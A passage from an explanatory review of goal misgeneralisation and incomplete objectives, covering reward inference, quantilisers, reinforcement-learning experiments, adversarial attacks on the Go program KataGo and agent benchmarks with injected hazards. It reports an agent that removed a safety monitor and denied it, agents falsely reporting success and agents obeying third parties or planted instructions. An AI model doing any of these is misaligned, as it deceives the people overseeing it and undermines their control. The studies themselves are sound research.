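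Here $w^*$ lists the true weights on each type of terrain, $\tilde{w}$ lists the weights Alice wrote, and $\tilde{\phi}$ counts how often a robot following her reward would cross each type on the training maps. The number $\beta$ expresses how good the robot takes her to be at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate $w$:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

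where $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written.

No route on the training maps crosses lava, so the lava count is zero whichever reward she writes. The weight on lava therefore disappears from both the numerator and the denominator. Her reward provides evidence about grass, which her robot could have crossed but didn't, and none about lava. If the robot's initial beliefs about the two were independent, its belief about lava does not change.

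A robot that is uncertain about the reward for crossing lava may still cross it. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each step loses the robot 1 point. A five-step shortcut over one square of lava scores 5 before any reward for the lava, and an eight-step detour scores 2. If the robot considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely as the extra reward for the lava, the shortcut still scores 5 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot maximise the worst case instead. It then takes the detour, because the shortcut could score −5 and the detour always scores 2.

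Tests of the method used small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had lava, which covered 5% of them. With a reliable detector for each terrain, a robot using the method avoided the lava far better than one that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed in training, but at test time lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot using the method went to the target that both sensors recognised.

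In harder tests, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 raw numbers for each square. The method worked about as well as before when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did much worse when she based her reward on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. Her reward was then not a linear function of the raw numbers, so the robot had to both find a linear reward that matched the resulting behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about it.

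The main drawback is lost opportunity. If the unfamiliar square holds a pot of gold worth +10, the robot in the numerical example passes up 15 points and takes the detour for 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot ask the designer questions. The method also takes a lot of computation, because calculating $\tilde{Z}(w)$ requires working out how a robot would behave under every reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use approximations, one of which treats her reward as a set of demonstrations on the training maps.

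Inverse reward design fails if no candidate reward comes close to the true one. For example, if terrain is recorded as colour values, a reward that adds up amounts of red, green and blue is unlikely to express "avoid lava". The method also assumes that the designer's reward produces good behaviour in the training environment. If the parcel robot earned its points there by lifting and setting down the same parcel all day, the method would treat that behaviour as roughly what the engineers wanted.

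Even the assumption that a reward suits some known environment may not hold. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the written reward as dependent on the designer's true preferences but, given those preferences, statistically independent of the agent's environment. Such a reward isn't tied to any particular environment that a robot could use as a reference when judging where to trust it.

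### Optimising less

Another response is to accept that the objective is incomplete and optimise it less strongly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantiliser. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, illustrates the problem with a system that maximises its stock-market winnings with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser instead starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as what human traders do. It ranks these actions by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

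No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost $c \ge 0$ that the objective omits, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

If human traders cause an average of 0.1 units of hidden damage, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ causes at most 1 unit on average, whatever form the damage takes. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, no other method does better if all we know about the true cost is that its average under the base distribution is bounded. The guarantee is useful only if that average is low. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people may forget to include some failures in a reward, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

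How much performance this sacrifices depends on what people already do. Suppose warehouse managers have allocated between 0 and 50 hours to speed, with every amount equally common, and their choices have an average value of 13.3. A quantiliser that ranks these choices by $\sqrt{a}$ with $q = 0.2$ picks between 40 and 50 hours and achieves an average value of 14.1, while a full optimiser gets 10. If the managers' choices had ranged from 0 to 100 hours, the quantiliser would pick between 80 and 100 and average 12.5, which is worse than copying the managers, so the guarantee limits harm but does not ensure an improvement.

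The quantiliser's guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. With $q = 0.1$, a harmful sequence of three separate choices can become 1,000 times as likely. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose observed reward is sometimes false, and finds that quantilising may give up much of the observed reward but still often gain true reward. The paper's bound can be much weaker if the agent must spend most of its time travelling between rewarding states.

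### Whether general-purpose systems are bound to fail

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI meets the conditions for a severe form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It concludes that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise such systems.

Maier and colleagues' first premise is that no trained system fully achieves its objective, because training searches a limited class of networks, uses finite data and stops before finding the best parameters. This is true, but a single misclassified image would be enough to make it so, and we can't infer from it how far systems fall short. The second premise is that no formal objective captures everything developers want, which is plausible for systems meant to satisfy human preferences in general. They add that even one person's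 preferences rarely form a coherent utility function. This is a problem for their next step, which requires a well-defined goal to compare with the measure.

That step relies on theorems by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, Lê-Nguyên Hoang and Adrien Majka about what happens to a system's score on the true goal, $G$, as developers select for ever higher scores on the objective, $M$. The result depends on the discrepancy $\xi = M - G$. If extreme values are more common in $G$ than in $\xi$, selection keeps helping. If they are more common in $\xi$, meaning that $\xi$ has the thicker tail, the top scorers are increasingly systems with large discrepancies, and further selection becomes useless or even harmful. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default, since a discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves open.

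Thick tails alone do not show that selection leaves people worse off than picking at random. If $\xi$ is statistically independent of $G$, a system that is better by the true goal has at least as good a chance of passing any threshold on $M$, so the systems that pass are on average no worse than the whole pool. Selection may stop helping, but it does no harm. To do harm, the discrepancy $\xi$ has to be larger where $G$ is lower, as in the warehouse, where every hour spent on speed is taken from care. That example has no thick tails, because both quantities are bounded. Trade-offs between what the objective rewards and what it omits are therefore better evidence of danger than the number of omissions.

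Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover specific families of distributions and that nobody can tell in advance which case applies. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also makes it hard to call the harmful case the default. It weakens their suggestion to stop training early or use smaller networks, because developers cannot tell whether a limit is strict enough if they do not know where further optimisation becomes harmful. Developers already restrain optimisation to some extent by penalising a language model for moving far from its earlier version. This resembles a quantiliser's use of a base distribution, but without the same guarantee.

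The final step, from a bad objective to loss of human control, also assumes instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with many different goals would all benefit from staying in operation and resisting correction. Maier and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on this assumption and cite philosophers who dispute it. Their argument gives good reason to expect incomplete objectives in general-purpose systems, but much less reason to expect those objectives to lead to catastrophe.

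### Systems that need no idea of their purpose

A thermostat switches the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C, with no representation of comfort or health. If someone puts its sensor beside an open window, it heats the house all day, but the boiler can do little worse than cause a large bill and a stuffy room. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the omitted attributes have a high floor. A simple autopilot holds a heading and altitude with no information about why the passengers are travelling. A plane can come to much more harm than a house, but engineers have worked out the speeds and weather in which the autopilot is reliable, and pilots take over outside them. In both cases, people thought about the purpose beforehand, and the limits keep the machine within the situations they considered.

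On this view, designers should focus on enforceable limits, and whether a machine understands its purpose does not matter. The argument is strong where people can describe the conditions and keep the machine inside them. Public roads are harder to describe. An operator can keep its cars out of snow, but listing every unusual arrangement of ordinary things is more difficult. Waymo, for example, had to recall software because its driverless cars had passed stopped school buses.

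The lava experiments support this view. A plain rule against terrain absent from the training maps would also have kept Alice's robot off the lava, without any inference about her wishes, but neither that rule nor inverse reward design can tell lava from gold. A robot would need information about what each does and which results matter to Alice. It can therefore be cautious without a representation of purpose, but having one helps it act well in situations that nobody foresaw. How useful the representation is depends on the drawbacks of caution. A parcel robot can stop and wait, or follow a policy of asking for help, while a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

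### Purposes stated in words

Designers of language models can explain to the system what they want, which Alice could not do. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of what that is.

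An instruction thus has much the same role as the written reward in inverse reward design. It is strong evidence of what someone wants but does not fully define it, so other evidence can add to it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection in the Model Spec on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions.

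The Spec also limits how far a model should go beyond its instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on two opposite errors. A model that follows only the literal instructions fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". But if it privately decides what someone really wants, it replaces that person's judgement with its own. If a user asks it to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but should not treat its prediction of regret as their decision. An earlier OpenAI post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, describes the broadest purpose, benefiting humanity, as the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

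Under the Spec, models should also support attempts to correct them or shut them down, which resembles the condition under which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's revisable objectives work. They should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. The update lets users override the general principle of controlling side effects, a change Mowshowitz regrets.

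A purpose in a document affects behaviour only if training makes the model act on it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. The choice of examples also matters. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and fail to teach what it requires in difficult cases. If every value supports the same answer, a model cannot learn from the example which value should prevail in a conflict, just as a robot cannot learn whether the bay or the wall matters from a warehouse where the bay is at the north wall.

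## Experiments with small reinforcement learning agents

Theory does not determine which goal an agent learns when several fit its training equally well. For a particular agent, researchers can find out by training it in a simple game, then changing one feature of the game and observing what it does.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the game, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot do well by memorising one sequence of moves. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. Then they put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles,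 but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often their agents would miss the coin if it were invisible, and found that the agents missed the visible coin less often than this, so it had some influence. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. The two results differ on whether the coin had a slight effect or none, but in both experiments the agents mostly headed for the end of the level.

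Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and higher percentages reduced it further.

The researchers' formal test for goal misgeneralisation compares how well a goal-seeking agent and an arbitrary program explain a path. To check the test, they scripted paths on a small grid to represent each kind of failure. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-seeking agent had produced the paths to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for the paths of a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they had to propose a goal and check whether it fitted the behaviour.

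The agent's behaviour was consistent with both "move right" and "go to the tall wall at the end". To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which supports "move right".

The same test showed that two parts of the agent's network had learned different proxies for the coin. The actor picks the actions, and the critic estimates future reward; these estimates guide the actor's training. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent kept going. Engineers therefore cannot assume that an agent's value estimates show which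 goal it is pursuing.

### Colour, shape and keys

In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the trained mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep relying on a proxy even if it is sometimes wrong during training.

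In another maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on location. It then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the only path to the gem passed through the line. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow objects, so whether this result is a failure depends on which the designer wanted.

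In the keys and chests game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. The proxy, collecting keys, was a means to the intended goal of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such a proxy is easier to learn because the agent reaches keys more often than it opens chests.

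### A partner that goes the wrong way

Langosco and colleagues created each of these ambiguities deliberately. Shah and colleagues describe a failure that arose unintentionally, in an agent that other researchers had built to study learning by imitation. The agent has to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It earns a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, an expert program that knew the order often accompanied the agent, and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the order after the expert had gone.

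Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a program that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, scoring far worse than an agent that moved at random. The reward had been correct throughout training, and the agent received its latest reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. But no partner in training had been wrong, so following the partner had worked as well as finding the right order.

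When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck. In this game, that was better than skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, because standing still or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1, while following the bad partner produces a large negative score.

An agent can also create the unfamiliar conditions itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around, so they learned to concentrate on shields. In 200-step games, they often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though they still collected some. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on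 the full 200 steps.

Continued learning can correct such a failure, but only if the environment can recover. In a third game, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. Early in training, the agent is so unskilled that chopping faster always earns more points. Once it becomes skilled, it cuts down nearly every tree, then earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. With the lowest regrowth rate set to zero, the agent drives the trees to extinction and can never recover.

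Experimenters usually built the ambiguity into these games, so the results do not show how often ordinary training produces it. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring this by taking the features that stay constant in a training environment, varying them one at a time in tests, and counting how many changes lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a larger and more systematic set of cases. They trained agents in small mazes to reach one of 12 objects, such as a red cross, made from three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and another 96 had a second stage in which the goal was one of eight red or black objects. They then put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first.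 For these tests they added a new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

The 108 agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, so that the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

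They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict which object the agent chose more often in the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.73% of these predictions were correct. This average includes 190 more agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in some mazes. The result shows that the choices were consistent, but not that anyone could have predicted them from the agents' training, because each agent's scores came from its own choices on other pairs.

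Shape usually influenced the choices of Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The preference for shape differs from the result of Langosco and colleagues, whose agent chose the yellow gem over the line. Both teams used convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, so neither preference is a general property of that design. Even one of Brown and Young's agents, which was trained on a red diamond, went mainly for red objects.

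Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage had a weaker effect on the agent's preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross favoured red more strongly, but favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

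Brown and Young's method for predicting choices from training history, called latent policy gradients, accounts for these patterns. It assumes that an agent gives each object a value $v$, which is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the agent reaches $a$ first with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}}$$

where the 1 stands for the possibility that it reaches neither. The method then simulates how training changes the values. If a stage has one object and runs long enough, it brings the value of that object to a fixed level. The necessary increase comes mostly from the features that the network learns most readily.

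Suppose the fixed level is 2, all features are equally easy to learn and all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. When training on a red cross begins, the red cross already has a value of 1, because it is red. Training adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends with values of 1.5 for red, 1 for diamond and 0.5 for cross. It would therefore tend to choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, although its latest training rewarded only a cross. An agent trained only on the red cross would have values of 1 for red and 1 for cross.

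With 57 adjustable numbers shared by all 298 agents, the method predicted the more frequent choice in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded attempts that reached neither object. They calculated these figures on the data used to fit the method, but it fitted training histories left out of that data almost as well. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.28% of cases, so the earlier stage matters. Ignoring the order of the stages reduced accuracy only to 87.10%.

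Each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same network design and training algorithm. The objects also suit the method because each combines one colour and one shape, whereas a goal such as "deliver the parcel unbroken" may not divide into features whose values add up.

### Choosing what to train on

CoinRun agents needed only modest variety in coin placement to learn to pursue the coin. Besides the 2% result, Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that other games can require much more variety. In two of its three maze games, agents trained on randomly generated levels kept pursuing the proxy until the goal and the proxy called for different actions in about 10% of those levels. In the third game, 1% was enough, so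 no single percentage is safe for every task.

The paper explains why training levels in which the goal and the proxy call for different actions may have no effect if they are rare. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels, and suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and training may stop once the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can meet this threshold. For example, if one training warehouse in a hundred has its dispatch bay at the south wall, a parcel robot that always drives north can average 0.99. If training stops at 0.99, it may produce this robot, which delivers nothing in a building with a south-wall bay.

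The proposed remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average, with performance measured by regret, the shortfall from the best possible expected score. For policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, this is

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

The goal of minimax regret training is to find the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The robot that always drives north has a regret of 1 in a building with a south-wall bay, so this training rules it out however rare such buildings are. The paper proves that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score for any mix of the levels considered. Using regret instead of the raw score also prevents training from concentrating on levels where even a perfect agent would score badly.

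In practice, a second program searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. Some versions can only store and replay levels that have already appeared, while others also edit them. In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, every version the researchers tried learned the right goal when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while ordinary random training failed at that share. The best version succeeded in all three games at every share above zero tested, down to one level in 100,000.

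That version calculated the best possible score in each level with a route-finding algorithm, which is feasible in a maze of 15 by 15 squares but not in a busy warehouse. When the same method had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score so far, it did worse at keys and chests than ordinary random training. Agents rarely scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the program underestimated how much better they could have done there. When the share of training levels in which the goal and the proxy differed was zero, the method worked only if its edits could create such levels.

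### Gaps in superhuman Go programs

Searching for failures and training on them has been much less successful in the board game Go. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could see the copy's responses to any position but not its parameters, and they used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

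The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The opponent is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online.

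This is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralisation, because KataGo still plays to win but misjudges one kind of position. The rules of Go had not changed, but the opponent created positions that KataGo had rarely or never encountered in games against itself. Its high average level of play had concealed the weakness. Although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited it before.

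In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacking program soon lost almost every game, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two defences of their own. The table gives win rates for the attacking programs. KataGo is superhuman when it uses about 64 or more search steps per move.

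| Program attacked | Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
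| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 512 | 91% (a different trick) | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice that included newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

A different trick, which involves no ring, gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing.

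The nine rounds resemble minimax regret training, since one program searched for weaknesses and the other trained on the weaknesses found. By the end, the defender could beat every earlier attacker but not new ones. Most of the new attacks still used rings, with slight differences in size or in the stones inside. Human players handle these variations equally easily, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably work against the next.

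Tseng and colleagues also replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images, and that program lost to rings too. They think self-play is the likely cause, because a program that practises only against itself meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

The defences did make some attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the modified program at 512 search steps became less effective when that program searched more. But training the attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. The newest official network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to later versions of KataGo.

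## Experiments with language model agents in changed environments

Unlike the maze agents, which had to infer their task from rewards, a language model agent gets its goal as a written instruction. It works towards that goal by running commands, calling software tools or operating a screen. To test how it copes with changed conditions, researchers usually keep the instruction and the standard of success the same, change something in the agent's surroundings, and compare success rates. The changed task must still be solvable, or researchers could learn nothing about the agent from its failure.

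### Breaking an assumption behind a success

An agent that has to save a file usually assumes it can write to the working folder. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built an automated procedure called AGNI that finds such an assumption in a successful run and makes it false, for example by making the folder read-only. The instruction does not mention the change. An agent can still succeed if it finds out what is wrong and restores its write access.

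AGNI starts with an ordinary command-line task and has GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, attempt it several times. If at least one attempt succeeds, a language model lists what the runs relied on and proposes changes. AGNI then builds each changed environment along with a new reference solution. It keeps the changed task only if the new solution works, the old one fails, and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once without cheating the grader.

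Singh and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each original task and each changed task. The table covers two of their three task sets, with 140 pairs from Endless Terminals and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original / changed | Share of successes lost | Terminal-Bench 2, original / changed | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% / 74.5% | 23% | 88.8% / 79.7% | 10% |
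| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% / 61.9% | 34% | 75.9% / 46.6% | 39% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% / 74.7% | 19% | 73.8% / 61.4% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% / 74.2% | 17% | 66.0% / 54.0% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% / 29.4% | 63% | 28.0% / 13.3% | 53% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% / 35.5% | 51% | 40.0% / 16.6% | 59% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% / 23.6% | 63% | 21.1% / 6.9% | 67% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks, but scores on the original tasks did not reliably predict how much worse. GPT-5.4-mini solved more of the original tasks than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, but far fewer of the changed ones.

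These figures don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because AGNI discards any change that leaves the old solution working. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also uneven. That model had already solved every changed task at least once, which favours it, but the broken assumptions came from its own runs, which may disadvantage it. The changes also mattered to the other models, since successful runs that bypassed the change were rare, at 2.7% or less.

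In a further test on the Endless Terminals tasks, the instruction described exactly what had changed but not how to handle it. This recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task, and the rest from difficulty handling the change even when the agent knew about it.

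### Noticing a change and working out what it is

An agent can fail to discover a change because it never notices anything unusual, or because it notices a problem but misjudges the cause. To separate these failures, Singh and colleagues had a language model label each step of the runs on changed tasks. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok-4.20 noticed a change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to repeat an approach that had already failed.

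More reasoning between steps helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.9% at its highest. Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium setting.

Some faults are harder to notice than a read-only folder because they produce no error message. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 382 tasks from jobs such as hospital triage and customs processing. In some runs, the agent's tools returned obvious errors, such as a timeout. In others, they returned incomplete or outdated data without warning, such as only the first item or two of a list. All these faults were temporary, so an agent could get the correct data by asking again.

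Nine models completed an average of 67.5% of tasks when there were no faults, 62.6% with obvious errors, 53.4% with silent faults and 54.4% with a mixture of both. Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate fell from 71.5% to 68.1% with obvious errors, but to 53.9% with silent faults. An obvious error prompts the agent to try again, but the agent can mistake a silent fault, such as an incomplete list, for a correct result.

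A language model simulates each workplace in OccuBench by generating the tools' responses. This lets Hu and colleagues cover many jobs, but it makes the scores depend on the simulator. When they used GPT-5.2 as the simulator instead of a Gemini model, the average score of eight agents in fault-free environments fell from 67.9% to 29.3%. In one case, GPT-5.2 invented two empty hospital rooms, and the agent failed because it put a patient in one of them.

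### Practice with changed environments

Training on changed tasks can improve adaptation, at least to similar changes. Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on several sets of 8,000 tasks, then tested it on Endless Terminals tasks not used in training.

| Training | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% |
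| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| As above, with the agent labelling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

For the last row, the agent had to label each action, for example as an inspection, a diagnosis or a revision. Extra rewards for desirable sequences of these labels raised the score on changed tasks by at most about one percentage point, and one such reward lowered it to 25.1%.

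Ordinary training with a different method, called ECHO, also raised success on changed tasks to 26.3%, almost as much as adding changed tasks did. But it raised success on original tasks to 68.7%, so the gap between the two scores remained large. A better general training method can therefore make an agent more useful in changed conditions without narrowing this gap.

The benefit may also be narrow, because AGNI produced the changes used in both training and testing. On changed tasks from another collection, TB-Lite, success rose only from 2.7% to 5.0% when the training set included changed versions of the same tasks.

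### Following the wrong person

An agent may understand its surroundings and still act for someone other than its user. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) presents BACKDROP, a test that measures this problem alongside more technical ones. It uses 618 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps for activities such as email and payments. Each task has a clean version, versions with one everyday hazard, and a version with all the hazards that suit the task, usually four. The instruction and the correct result are the same in every version of a task.

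| Hazard | What the agent encounters | Average share of clean-version successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Someone other than the user, often a friend or relative, asks for a change to the task | 42.2% |
| Fault | One of the agent's own actions returns an error that leaves open whether it took effect | 21.8% |
| Boundary | A message asks for an action in an app that the task does not require | 19.3% |
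| Injection | A record contains a planted instruction to do something unrelated | 9.7% |

With all the hazards present, the average success rate of 16 models falls from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate falls from 96.6% to 56.0%.

The fault tests whether an agent can diagnose what went wrong. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers, and the first payment returned an error although it had gone through. In one attempt, the agent checked its payment history and then paid the other seven. In another, it paid the first coworker again without checking. Both attempts passed AppWorld's original evaluation, which checked who had received a payment and whether each payment was $200, but not whether anyone had been paid twice.

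The authority tests examine whose wishes the agent serves. When the agent read the relevant message, it followed a request from someone other than the user in 46.2% of runs, but a planted instruction in only 19.5%. Training against planted instructions may not help much when the request comes from a real acquaintance and looks reasonable. Like the agent that followed a bad partner to the wrong spheres, these agents competently follow guidance they should not have trusted. Whether this counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on what the developers' training rewarded, which these experiments cannot show.

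Some of the failures are disputable. In 195 of the 206 scenarios behind these tasks, Lia and Roy Dipta added a sentence to the user's request asking the agent to read the user's messages first. In one scenario, this sentence said that some emails might concern the task, which an agent could reasonably take as a sign that the user wanted it to act on them. But the agent's standing instructions told it to do only what the user explicitly asked, and an unsure agent can still tell the user about the conflict. In about half of the runs where the agent read the message, it followed the request and reported success.

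The share of runs in which an agent falsely reported success, by claiming to have finished an unfinished task or to have done something it had not, rose from 27.4% in the clean version to 61.4% in the version with all the hazards. Most of this increase comes from agents failing more often, since the share of failed runs with a false report rose only from 81% to 88%. That share rose much more for some strong models, from 62% to 82% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 51% to 87% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

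The hazards lower the success rate by 38.2 percentage points when planted together, less than the 67.3-point sum of their separate effects. Lia and Roy Dipta infer that different hazards often cause failures on the same tasks. This overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded more often with all the hazards (56.0%) than with the authority hazard alone (45.6%), as did GPT-6 Astra. Perhaps one suspicious message makes these models more careful with the rest.

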